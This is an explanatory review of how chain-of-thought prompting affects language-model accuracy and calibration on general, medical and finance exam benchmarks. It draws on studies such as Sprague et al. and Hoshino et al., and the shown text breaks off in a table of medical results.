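# Chain-of-Thought Prompting on Knowledge Questions: Accuracy and Calibration in Medicine, General Exams and Finance

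## What is being compared, and how are accuracy and calibration measured?

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user instructs a large language model to write out reasoning steps before it gives its answer. The usual alternative is direct answering, where the model is told to answer at once. The choice can matter because the model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, so the answer depends partly on any reasoning the model has already written.

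The term "chain-of-thought prompting" dates from 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues got models to solve more arithmetic and logic problems by putting a few examples with written-out solutions in the prompt. The same year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect with no examples, using little more than the phrase "Let's think step by step".

Researchers still disagree about how much chain-of-thought prompting helps with knowledge questions, where the main difficulty is knowing a fact. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that the gains are concentrated in symbolic questions, which can be translated into an agreed formal system such as arithmetic or logic. By their definition, 12 × 4 is symbolic, unlike a puzzle about where along a river one could catch water in an upright cup. Exams for doctors and financial analysts contain both symbolic and non-symbolic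 problems, sometimes within a single question.

### One question under two prompts

The general exam MMLU includes this question: "Which of the following is NOT a symptom of anaphylaxis?" The options are (a) stridor, a harsh noise in breathing, (b) bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, (c) severe wheeze and (d) rash. Answering requires no calculation, only the knowledge that anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, typically makes the heart race.

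In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave seven models such questions under two prompts. The direct prompt begins "Please respond with only the letter of the solution" and forbids any other text. The chain-of-thought prompt begins "Please think step by step before answering, considering at least three steps". Both require the letter in a fixed format, so a complete direct response to the anaphylaxis question is `{'sol': 'b'}`.

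Under the chain-of-thought prompt, one model first described anaphylaxis correctly, including the rapid heartbeat. It then classed all four options as symptoms, even bradycardia (a slow heartbeat), which left no option to choose. It still answered (b). The grading program reads only the answer tag, so this response counts as correct. Accuracy on these tests therefore measures only whether the final letter is correct, even if the reasoning does not support it.

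Answer extraction means getting the letter out of a response. A direct answer contains little besides the letter, but in a chain of thought the program has to find it after several hundred characters of prose, usually by searching for a set phrase. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) searches for the words "answer is" followed by a letter, then tries a looser pattern, and picks an option at random if both fail. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) scores an unreadable response as wrong.

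These rules can move a comparison by several points. When Sprague and colleagues ran MMLU-Pro with worked examples in the prompt, their program could not read 1.0% of the direct answers from Google's Gemma 2 9B and 14.1% of its chain-of-thought answers. If unreadable answers count as wrong, that model cannot score above 85.9% with chain-of-thought. Microsoft's Phi-3 Small showed the opposite pattern, with 9.1% of direct answers and 1.8% of chain-of-thought answers unreadable. Sprague and colleagues also checked that the models followed the prompts by recording where in each response the answer began. On MMLU, it began about 19 characters in under the direct prompt and between 277 and 834 characters in, depending on the model, under the chain-of-thought prompt.

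A third way of scoring uses no generated text. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) used it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, which introduced MMLU. They ended each prompt with "Answer:" and compared the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D as the next token. The most probable letter was the prediction. This is the purest form of direct answering, since the model writes nothing, and it avoids errors in extracting an answer from the model's text.

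The quantity that most studies report is the accuracy difference: accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting minus accuracy with direct answering, in percentage points. On a test of $n$ questions, let $h$ be the number that a model gets wrong directly and right with reasoning, and $u$ the number that go the opposite way. Then

$$\text{accuracy difference} = 100 \cdot \frac{h-u}{n}.$$

A difference near zero may therefore mean that reasoning changed nothing, or that it repaired and spoiled about equally many answers.

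### Instructions, worked examples and reasoning models

People use "chain of thought" loosely for three separate things, and a study can vary one of them without the others.

The simplest chain-of-thought prompt contains the question and an instruction to reason in steps, with no examples. Researchers call this zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

Few-shot prompting puts solved questions before the one the model has to answer. The examples in a direct prompt give only the answers, while those in a chain-of-thought prompt give worked solutions that end in the answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested MedGemma, Google's medical language model, with zero or three examples, and each of these with and without reasoning. They can therefore attribute a change in accuracy to the instruction or to the examples, which a study that compares a bare question with a prompt full of worked solutions cannot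 do. Fu and colleagues' two prompts are both one-shot, since each puts a solved problem about a car's average speed before the question about allergy. The direct version gives only the letter of the answer to the speed problem, and the chain-of-thought version gives the full calculation.

Reasoning models are trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, even if the prompt doesn't request it. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) studied six such models, with about 4 to 33 billion parameters, and allowed each response up to 4,096 tokens. These models reason without being told to "think step by step", and an instruction to give "only the letter" may shorten the visible answer without stopping the reasoning before it. Comparing the two prompts therefore doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning,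 unless the experimenter can switch the reasoning off. Sprague and colleagues note that even ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 write out steps by default when given a reasoning problem, which is why a direct prompt has to forbid it explicitly.

Self-consistency, which belongs to none of these, samples several chains of thought for the same question and uses the most common answer. Sprague and colleagues left it out of their pooled comparison because it requires several times as much computation as a single response. They also left out models specially trained to reason.

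### What the benchmarks contain

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. The benchmarks below differ widely in how much they test recall, reasoning about a case, or calculation.

MedQA comes from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, and most research in English uses the American part. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) reports that, of 100 American questions examined, 98 described a patient and only 2 asked for a single fact. In the mainland Chinese part, three quarters asked for a single fact. In one American example, a 57-year-old man has a weak, wasted forearm, a stiff leg with abnormal reflexes, and relatives with muscle trouble, and the solver must choose what is most likely associated with the cause. The solver has to recognise the nerve disease ALS, suspect the inherited form, and recall that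 mutations in the gene SOD1 can produce it, so the question requires both reasoning and factual knowledge.

MedMCQA holds 193,155 questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests, across 21 subjects. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) sorted a quarter of them by hand into types that range from plain facts and definitions to diagnosis, treatment and multi-step reasoning, and they describe most of the questions as open-ended. *Medmarks* (2026) describes the questions as requiring both factual recall and reasoning, and *SEMA-RAG* (2026) describes them as requiring both memorised facts and their clinical use. The questions average about 13 tokens, compared with 117 in the American part of MedQA. This leaves little room to describe a patient and suggests that most of the questions test recall. Calculation is probably rare, since Pal and colleagues deleted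 questions that contained words such as "equation" or "graph".

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) mainly tests reading, although it looks like a test of knowledge. Its questions are the titles of research articles, such as whether statins before heart bypass surgery reduce a later rhythm disorder. The model receives the article's abstract without its conclusion and has to answer yes, no or maybe. In a sample of 200 questions, 96.5% required reasoning about the numbers in the abstract. A program that always answers "yes" would score 55%. Some studies, such as *SEMA-RAG*, withhold the abstract and make the system find its own evidence. With neither the abstract nor a search tool, the same questions become a hard test of recall, so a PubMedQA score means little unless we know which version was used.

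MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers 57 subjects, from US foreign policy to college mathematics. Students collected its questions from free practice material, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Most subjects mainly test recall, but a sizeable minority of questions require calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3, the largest model they tested, correctly completed a prompt about the order of arithmetic operations but got (1 + 1) × 2 wrong.

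MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, built after the best models had reached similarly high scores on the original. MMLU is now too easy for the strongest systems, according to *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026). Wang and colleagues ran eight small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. They added science and engineering problems from other collections and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. The filter removed many easy factual questions and the additions brought in multi-step derivations, so MMLU-Pro also has a larger share of symbolic questions.

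Finance studies often use CFA-style exams or FinQA. CFA-style exams imitate those for the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification, which has three levels. The first has separate multiple-choice questions, the second groups questions around short business cases, and the third adds written answers. All three test recall of definitions and ethical rules as well as valuation arithmetic. FinQA supplies text and tables from companies' financial reports and requires a number, such as a percentage change between two years. The model must find the right figures and calculate with them, but needs little recall.

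| Benchmark | Test questions | Answer format | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US) | 1,273 | 4 options | Case reasoning plus recall |
| MedMCQA | 6,150 | 4 options | Recall, some case reasoning |
| PubMedQA | 500 | yes, no, maybe | Reading numerical results |
| MMLU | 14,079 | 4 options | Recall, calculation in some subjects |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | up to 10 options | Calculation and recall |
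| CFA-style exams | varies | mostly 3 options | Recall, cases and calculation |
| FinQA | 1,138 | a number | Reading and calculation |

The FinQA count is the one Khanmohammadi and colleagues give for their version of the test set. The standard error of an accuracy $a$ on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. At 75% accuracy, this is 1.2 points on MedQA and 1.9 on PubMedQA, so a difference of a point or two on either test could easily be due to chance.

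### Confidence, and what it means for confidence to be right

Accuracy does not measure how confident a model is in its answers. *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (Wang, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) explains that confidence matters in medicine because confident wrong answers endanger patients, and a system that is unsure of everything is useless. Confidence here means a probability attached to an answer, which researchers get from three sources.

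- Answer-token probability is the probability that the model gives to the token stating its choice, such as "b". After a chain of thought, this is a probability given the question and the model's own reasoning together.
- Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, as a number or in words that a program converts to a number.
- Vote share comes from self-consistency. If 7 of 10 sampled answers are (b), the confidence in (b) is 0.7. Khanmohammadi and colleagues point out that this becomes very expensive for reasoning models, whose chains can run to thousands of tokens each.

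A model has good calibration when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so that answers given with confidence 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. Suppose a model answers $n$ questions, with confidence $p_i$ in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the answers into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence and averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighting each group by its size:

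$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of right answers in the group and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is its average confidence. The best possible score is zero. The score depends somewhat on the choice of groups, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a group cancel out.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, and again lower is better:

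$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A second version of the Brier score adds up the squared distances over all the options of a question, so it can reach 2 instead of 1. Fu and colleagues presumably used this version, because they report scores as high as 0.80 on MMLU, which the version above could hardly produce unless a model got most questions wrong. Comparing Brier scores from different papers requires knowing which version each paper used.

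Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues tuned confidence estimators for AUROC alone, the estimators were often badly calibrated, and the researchers had to build a combined target to get both.

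Suppose, as an invented example, that a model answers 100 questions directly. It gives 60 answers with confidence 0.95, of which 48 are right, and 40 with confidence 0.65, of which 26 are right. Its overall accuracy is 74%. Accuracy is 0.80 in the first group, 0.15 below the model's confidence, and 0.65 in the second, equal to its confidence, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. When the model reasons before answering, it gives all 100 answers with confidence 0.98, and 80 are right. Accuracy rises by six points, but ECE doubles to 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18.

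| | Direct answering | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 80% |
| ECE | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Brier score | 0.201 | 0.192 |
| AUROC | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The Brier score improves slightly even though calibration has got worse. When all the answers in a group share one confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts, with $a$ for overall accuracy and $w_m$ for the share of answers in group $m$:

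$$\text{Brier} = \sum_m w_m\bigl(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr)^2 \;-\; \sum_m w_m\bigl(\text{acc}_m - a\bigr)^2 \;+\; a(1-a).$$

The first part of the Brier score, miscalibration, rises from 0.0135 to 0.0324. The second, credit for separating stronger answers from weaker ones, falls from 0.0054 to 0. The third, which depends only on accuracy, drops from 0.1924 to 0.16, and this outweighs the changes in the other two. A study could therefore present the same change as an improvement if it reports only the Brier score, or as a deterioration if it reports only ECE.

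This loss matters when someone uses the confidence to decide which answers to check. Suppose a hospital sends every answer with confidence below 0.80 to a doctor. With direct answering, the doctor reviews 40 answers, 14 of them wrong, and 12 errors among the rest go unchecked. After reasoning, the doctor reviews none, and all 20 errors go unchecked. Rescaling every 0.98 to 0.80 would reduce ECE to zero, but every answer would still have the same confidence, so the doctor could not tell which 20 are wrong.

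## How much does it help on general exams?

On MMLU, chain-of-thought prompting typically raises accuracy by two to five percentage points, and most of that gain comes from the minority of questions that need calculation or formal rules. On questions that mainly test recall, the average gain is close to zero. For example, chain-of-thought prompting lowers the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o in about as many recall subjects as it raises it.

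### What 110 papers and 14 models showed

The usual starting point is a study by Sprague and colleagues, which covers models available in 2024. They first collected other researchers' published results. From 4,642 papers at three machine learning and language processing conferences, they kept the 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering on the same model and dataset. These papers contain 1,218 such comparisons on 264 datasets. When a paper tried several prompts of either kind, Sprague and colleagues used the best one, so a poor direct prompt could not exaggerate the benefit of reasoning.

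Chain-of-thought prompting raised average accuracy by 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks such as sorting words, by 12.3 on mathematics and by 6.9 on logic. The other eleven categories, which include commonsense and encyclopedic knowledge, averaged 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without. Sprague and colleagues don't count this 0.7-point difference as a success. Because reasoning uses much more computation than answering directly, they argue that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount, for instance by pooling the answers to several direct prompts.

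Published comparisons differ in their prompts, models and scoring, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own, with 14 models on 20 datasets. The table gives the averages over all 14 models for prompts without worked examples.

| Type of question | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
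| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |

"Soft reasoning" here means reasoning in everyday language, as in solving a short murder mystery. The 4.2-point gain in the knowledge row combines four datasets with very different results. The average gain is 10.3 points on MMLU-Pro, 3.2 on MMLU and, on two sets of school science questions, 2.5 on ARC-Challenge and 0.8 on ARC-Easy.

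Even the 2.5-point gain on ARC-Challenge is partly an artefact of grading. Two of the 14 models, GPT-4o mini and Alibaba's Qwen 2 7B, account for more than half of the total gain, and the grading program could not read about a tenth of each model's direct answers.

The gains on MMLU and MMLU-Pro are small or moderate but real. Sprague and colleagues tested 182 differences between the two prompts on knowledge, commonsense and soft-reasoning questions, using a strict threshold to allow for the number of tests. Only 59 were statistically significant, including 26 of the 28 on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The wording of the instruction made little difference across the four versions they tried on Llama 3.1 8B. Worked examples made slightly more difference, with an average gain of 3.3 points without them and 2.5 with them for the ten models tested both ways on MMLU.

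### The equals-sign test

Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict when a chain of thought would turn a wrong answer on an MMLU question into a right one, using the words in the question and in the model's reasoning. A single character, "=", predicted this as well as the whole classifier did.

They therefore sorted the questions into two groups, according to whether an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's reasoning, and measured how much of the total gain each group supplied. For GPT-4o on MMLU, the total was 4.2 points, of which questions with an equals sign supplied 2.4 and all the others 1.8. Only 10.3% of the questions had one. Dividing each contribution by the size of its group gives the gain within the group:

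$$\frac{2.4}{0.103} \approx 23 \text{ points with "=",} \qquad \frac{1.8}{0.897} \approx 2 \text{ points without.}$$

GPT-4o thus gained more than ten times as much on a typical question with an equation as on a typical question without one.

This study is best known for finding that as much as 95% of the MMLU gain from chain-of-thought prompting comes from questions with an equals sign. That figure is close to the highest for any model, and the share for most models is far lower.

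| Model | MMLU gain | Share from "=" | MMLU-Pro gain | Share from "=" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0 | 9.8% | 1.6 | 79.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.1 | 28.6% | 3.8 | 50.7% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2.5 | 100% | 10.0 | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.9 | 94.0% | 11.4 | 97.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.9 | 51.9% | 10.0 | 85.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 72.1% | 16.2 | 91.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.2 | 66.9% | 20.6 | 89.0% |
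| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 57.6% | 17.7 | 96.7% |

These gains exclude questions on which a model gave no final answer, so they differ somewhat from the gains on the full test. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained only 0.2 points on all of MMLU, partly because the program could not read 3.2% of its chain-of-thought responses.

Across all 14 models, questions with an equals sign account for a median of about 62% of the gain on MMLU. Questions without one add about one and a half points to overall accuracy, which is small but still a large part of a total gain of only three or four points. The claim that reasoning helps almost exclusively with equations fits MMLU-Pro much better. There, questions with an equals sign account for close to 80% of the gain or more for every model except Mistral 7B.

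The test depends on what the model writes, so nobody can apply it until the model has written its reasoning, and the same question can fall into different groups for different models. It also misses questions that follow formal rules without equations. For example, questions in the MMLU subject Moral Scenarios describe two situations and ask whether each is clearly wrong, with options such as "Wrong, Not wrong". Sprague and colleagues point out that this amounts to answering two simple questions and combining the results, which is a symbolic step. Because these questions rarely involve an equation, the test counts any gain on them as non-symbolic.

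### Why MMLU-Pro gains more

GPT-4o's gain is about four times as large on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU. One reason is the mix of questions, since 44.1% of the MMLU-Pro questions have an equals sign, against 10.3% on MMLU. If GPT-4o gained as much on each kind of question as it does on MMLU, the new mix alone would produce

$$0.441 \times 23 + 0.559 \times 2 \approx 11 \text{ points.}$$

The actual gain is 17.7 points, so the mix explains only about half of the increase. The rest comes from the equation questions, on which GPT-4o gains about 39 points instead of 23, probably because they need longer derivations and because ten options make guessing or elimination harder. On the MMLU-Pro questions without an equals sign, the gain is only about 1 point, so reasoning is no more useful for non-mathematical questions than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro is much harder.

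The gain on MMLU-Pro also depends on whether the prompt includes worked examples. Without them, chain-of-thought prompting raised Qwen 2 72B's accuracy from 44.3% to 62.8%, a gain of 18.5 points, but the program could not read 12.2% of the model's direct answers. With worked examples, the unreadable share fell to 2.6% and direct accuracy rose to 51.6%, while chain-of-thought accuracy barely changed, so the gain shrank to 10.9 points.

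### Splitting MMLU by subject

Sorting by subject avoids the equals-sign test's dependence on a model's own output. Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026), in *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, looked for equals signs only in the questions, and used them to label whole subjects. They then extended each label to related subjects, so that elementary mathematics went with college mathematics. This gave 18 symbolic subjects and 39 knowledge subjects. With GPT-4o and no worked examples, they found:

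| | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic subjects | 75.45% | 90.38% | +14.93 |
| Knowledge subjects | 85.56% | 87.12% | +1.56 |
| All of MMLU | 83.26% | 87.86% | +4.60 |

The gain on knowledge subjects is close to the 1.69 points that GPT-4o gained on the medical benchmark MedMCQA. The overall score is an average of the two groups, weighted by their numbers of questions, so it reveals their relative sizes. If $k$ is the fraction of questions in knowledge subjects, then

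$$85.56\,k + 75.45\,(1-k) = 83.26, \qquad k \approx 0.77.$$

The overall gain then splits into

$$\underbrace{0.77 \times 1.56}_{\text{knowledge: } 1.2} \;+\; \underbrace{0.23 \times 14.93}_{\text{symbolic: } 3.4} \;=\; 4.6.$$

Knowledge subjects hold 77% of the questions but supply only 26% of the gain.

Even so, 26% is much more than the 5% that the well-known 95% figure would leave. This is partly because the 95% does not describe GPT-4o, for which questions without an equals sign supplied 42% of the gain. The rest of the difference comes from sorting by subject, which is cruder than sorting by question. A nutrition question that requires adding up calories counts as knowledge in the subject split, while an economics question that asks for a definition counts as symbolic. The subject split also puts 23% of MMLU in the symbolic group, more than twice the share of questions with an equals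 sign, so it is natural that this group accounts for more of GPT-4o's gain.

### Which subjects gain and which lose

Hoshino and colleagues also published GPT-4o's accuracy difference for each of the 57 subjects. Multiplying each difference by the number of questions in the subject gives the net number of correct answers gained or lost with reasoning.

| Subject | Questions | Accuracy difference | Net change in right answers |
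|---|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics | 270 | +40.4 | +109 |
| College physics | 102 | +23.5 | +24 |
| Moral scenarios | 895 | +14.3 | +128 |
| High school statistics | 216 | +12.5 | +27 |
| Professional law | 1,534 | +0.9 | +14 |
| High school biology | 310 | +0.3 | +1 |
| Moral disputes | 346 | −2.3 | −8 |
| Philosophy | 311 | −3.9 | −12 |
| High school world history | 237 | −4.2 | −10 |
| Global facts | 100 | −5.0 | −5 |

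GPT-4o gained a lot from chain-of-thought prompting in physics, which involves calculation, but almost nothing in biology, which is mostly recall.

The table also shows that most of the 1.56-point gain on knowledge subjects came from two of the 39 subjects. Reasoning produced a net gain of 169 right answers, and 155 of them were in Moral Scenarios and High School Statistics. Neither is a good test of recall, because Statistics requires calculation and Moral Scenarios requires combining two judgements. In the other 37 subjects, reasoning added a net 14 right answers across 9,730 questions, or 0.14 points. Accuracy rose in 17 of these subjects, fell in 17 and stayed the same in 3.

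If we count those two subjects as symbolic, the remaining knowledge subjects account for about 2% of GPT-4o's total gain on MMLU instead of 26%. This supports Sprague and colleagues' broader conclusion more strongly than their own equals-sign figure for GPT-4o does, but it covers only one model and one pair of prompts.

The losses are harder to interpret. Ten lost answers out of 237 in world history could be chance, and with 37 subjects some will always go down. A real loss is more likely where several models agree. Fu and colleagues ran seven models on all 57 subjects and found that reasoning had a negligible effect on accuracy in subjects such as history and moral disputes, and often reduced it. GPT-4o was one of the seven, so the two studies are not fully independent, but the other six models came mostly from other companies.

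The effect on knowledge subjects varied among the other models in Hoshino and colleagues' study. GPT-4o mini gained 3.38 points, from 77.18% to 80.56%, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B fell from 80.65% to 79.29%. Qwen2.5 gained 5.65 points on symbolic subjects, but the loss on the much larger knowledge group cancelled nearly all of that gain. Its overall score rose by only 0.24 points, which hides the opposite effects on the two groups.

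### Taking a vote

Self-consistency, which takes a vote over several chains of thought, was more accurate than a single chain in both groups of subjects. With five samples per question, GPT-4o's accuracy on knowledge subjects rose 0.73 points, from 87.12% to 87.85%, at about five times the cost. Another fifteen samples added only 0.19 points. On symbolic subjects, five samples added 0.94 points over a single chain and twenty added 1.56.

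Hoshino and colleagues looked at individual responses and found that the model can produce a different plausible argument each time, which is why a vote helps even with recall. One MMLU question asks at which stage of planning a programme someone would carry out a situation analysis. In one sampled response, the model reasoned that the analysis helps to define goals and chose the first stage, "Defining the program", which is correct. In another, it reasoned that detailed assessments belong to planning and chose the second. The answer from a single chain therefore depends partly on which argument the model happens to start. A vote removes some of that luck, provided that the right answer comes up more often than any one wrong answer.

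The vote share is also moderately correlated with whether the answer is right. Hoshino and colleagues measured correlations from 0.40, for knowledge subjects with five samples, to 0.46, for symbolic subjects with twenty samples, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Most answers with a high vote share are right, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

The 0.73-point gain should be read with caution. Hoshino and colleagues don't break the voting results down by subject, so Moral Scenarios may account for much of this gain too. They also don't test a vote over several direct answers, the equal-compute comparison that Sprague and colleagues recommend, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the reasoning and how much from asking repeatedly. The Qwen2.5 results are another reason for caution. On knowledge subjects, it scored 79.81% with five chains,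 below the 80.65% it reached by answering directly. It needed twenty chains to beat the direct answers, and then by only one point.

### Replications and newer models

Later tests have also found small gains on MMLU. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested three models from 2024 on 800 MMLU questions each and counted the answers that reasoning changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

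| Model | Accuracy difference | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +4.6 | 80 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.5 | 84 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +2.4 | 46 | 27 |

Reasoning changed whether the answer was right on 9% to 18% of the questions, several times the net gain. For every three wrong answers it corrected, it made about two right answers wrong. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, the same models gained 54 to 68 points.

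Only the first of the three MMLU gains was statistically significant after a correction for the study's 15 tests. One of Kurtulush's preregistered hypotheses was that reasoning would not improve accuracy on MMLU or would even reduce it, but no model's accuracy fell. The sample is weak because Kurtulush took the 800 questions in sequence instead of at random. If the file was in its usual alphabetical order, these questions run from abstract algebra to college biology and include only one mathematical subject.

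Direct answering has become harder to define for models released since 2025. Many have a thinking mode that the user can switch off, but switching it off does not always stop the reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six widely used models under six settings, from full thinking to a strict instruction to give only the answer. In one example, when asked for only the letter of an MMLU answer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-235B both wrote about the question first.

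Lei and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed fairly stable across settings. On open-ended questions, the strict instruction reduced accuracy by about 15 points on average in the five models whose thinking mode they could switch off completely. They also rewrote the same questions with and without answer options, and the models could answer without explanation much more easily when they saw the options. Multiple-choice exams such as MMLU may therefore understate how much a model depends on written reasoning when it has to produce the answer itself. The stable accuracy could also mean that the models kept reasoning a little under every setting, in which case the measured difference is smaller than the true one.

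Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, studied three models with adjustable reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Qwen3. Each model answered directly, then answered again with reasoning if its confidence in the direct answer was low. On a corrected version of MMLU, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B could match the accuracy of reasoning on every question with 30% to 50% fewer tokens. Even for these newer models, much of the reasoning on MMLU did not improve accuracy. Across seven pooled datasets, reasoning on every question beat direct answering by 16 to 26 points, but the pool includes GSM8K, so these figures are weak evidence of the gain on MMLU.

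The gains on MMLU-Pro have become larger. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by 22 to 34 points in the six configurations scored with both methods. The highest-scoring configuration went from 62.9% to 85.2%. These tests measure how much the text of a chain of thought helps a model when it answers, so they don't exactly repeat Sprague and colleagues' comparison of prompts. But they suggest that reasoning helps on MMLU-Pro at least as much as it did in 2024.

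### Where the scores stand

MMLU leaves little room for improvement. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scores 88.93% with twenty chains of thought per question, and Hoshino and colleagues note that similar scores had already been reported for other models. Gema and colleagues (2025) found errors in more than 9% of the questions, so better subject knowledge can't close all of the remaining gap. A model that answered every sound question correctly would score somewhere above 90%, depending on how often it matched the answer key on the faulty ones. The share of faulty questions is about twice GPT-4o's whole gain from chain-of-thought prompting, so a difference of a point or two between strong models is hard to interpret.

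MMLU-Pro can still separate models, although it too has less room left for scores to differ. In Sprague and colleagues' tests, the best score with chain-of-thought prompting was 73.4%, by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best configuration of 2026 scored nearly 12 points higher.

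## Does it help on medical exam questions?

Chain-of-thought prompting usually raises accuracy on medical exam questions by zero to three percentage points. Gains are most common on licensing questions that describe a patient. The average gain is close to zero on short factual questions, as it was on the recall subjects of MMLU, and most models do slightly worse on difficult cases from medical journals. Results for a single model can differ widely from these averages. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Chat lost ten points or more on each of three medical benchmarks.

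### Early results, 2022 to 2024

Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?*, gave MedQA questions to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. They tried 29 reasoning cues, the phrases that start the model's reasoning, on 100 questions. Accuracy ranged from 31% to 48% depending on the cue, compared with 39% for direct answering.

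The range of scores is weak evidence that a well-chosen cue matters. On 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, and the best of 29 attempts will look good partly by luck. Liévin and colleagues then ran five of the cues on the full test set of 1,273 questions.

| Cue | 100 questions | 1,273 questions |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 40% | 47.1% |
| The same, "like a medical expert" | 43% | 46.8% |
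| Step-by-step inductive reasoning | 48% | 46.0% |
| Differentiate "like a medical expert" | 47% | 45.6% |
| Derive the differential diagnosis | 48% | 45.1% |
| Direct answering | 39% | 46.0% |

The three cues that did best on the small sample did worst on the large one, where the plain "Let's think step by step" scored highest. The five cues averaged 46.1%, almost exactly the same as direct answering.

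Reasoning lowered InstructGPT's accuracy on the other two medical benchmarks with all five cues. Average accuracy on MedMCQA, the Indian entrance exam questions, fell from 44.0% to 40.4%. On PubMedQA, which mostly tests whether a model can read a research abstract, it fell from 73.2% to 59.9%.

Worked examples reduced this harm. Codex, a related OpenAI model trained on code as well as text, was given five solved questions before each new one. Its accuracy on MedQA was 56.2% with reasoning and 56.6% with direct answering. Reasoning still lowered its accuracy by 4.6 points on MedMCQA but raised it by 3.4 points on PubMedQA.

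Codex passed the licensing questions, scoring 60.2% against a pass mark of about 60%, but only after Liévin and colleagues sampled 100 chains of thought per question and took a vote. They tested voting over 100 direct answers on a smaller model, Vicuna 1.5 13B, where it added only 0.1 points on MedQA. Voting didn't help Vicuna's chains of thought either, so we can't tell from this test whether Codex's improvement came from the reasoning or from the repeated attempts.

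A medical expert on the team also read 50 of InstructGPT's chains of thought. Of the 34 that ended in a wrong answer, 29 contained a faulty reasoning step and 25 showed wrong or insufficient knowledge, but 22 also included a correct, relevant fact. Writing out the steps can't supply a fact that the model lacks, and the model may still misuse a fact it has.

By 2024, results on licensing questions had become more favourable. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, compared seven models on MedQA and two new sets. Medbullets has 308 practice questions in the style of the later, more clinical steps of the US licensing exam. The other set has 1,524 questions from JAMA Clinical Challenge, a series of real and unusually difficult patient cases, each with four answer options, published by the medical journal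 JAMA and its sister journals. The table gives the accuracy difference for the four-option version of each set.

| Model | MedQA | Medbullets | JAMA cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.8 | +4.9 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4 | +4.0 | +2.6 | −0.2 |
| PaLM 2 | +1.5 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.7 | +1.9 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | +2.1 | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| MedAlpaca 13B | −0.5 | −1.3 | −0.8 |
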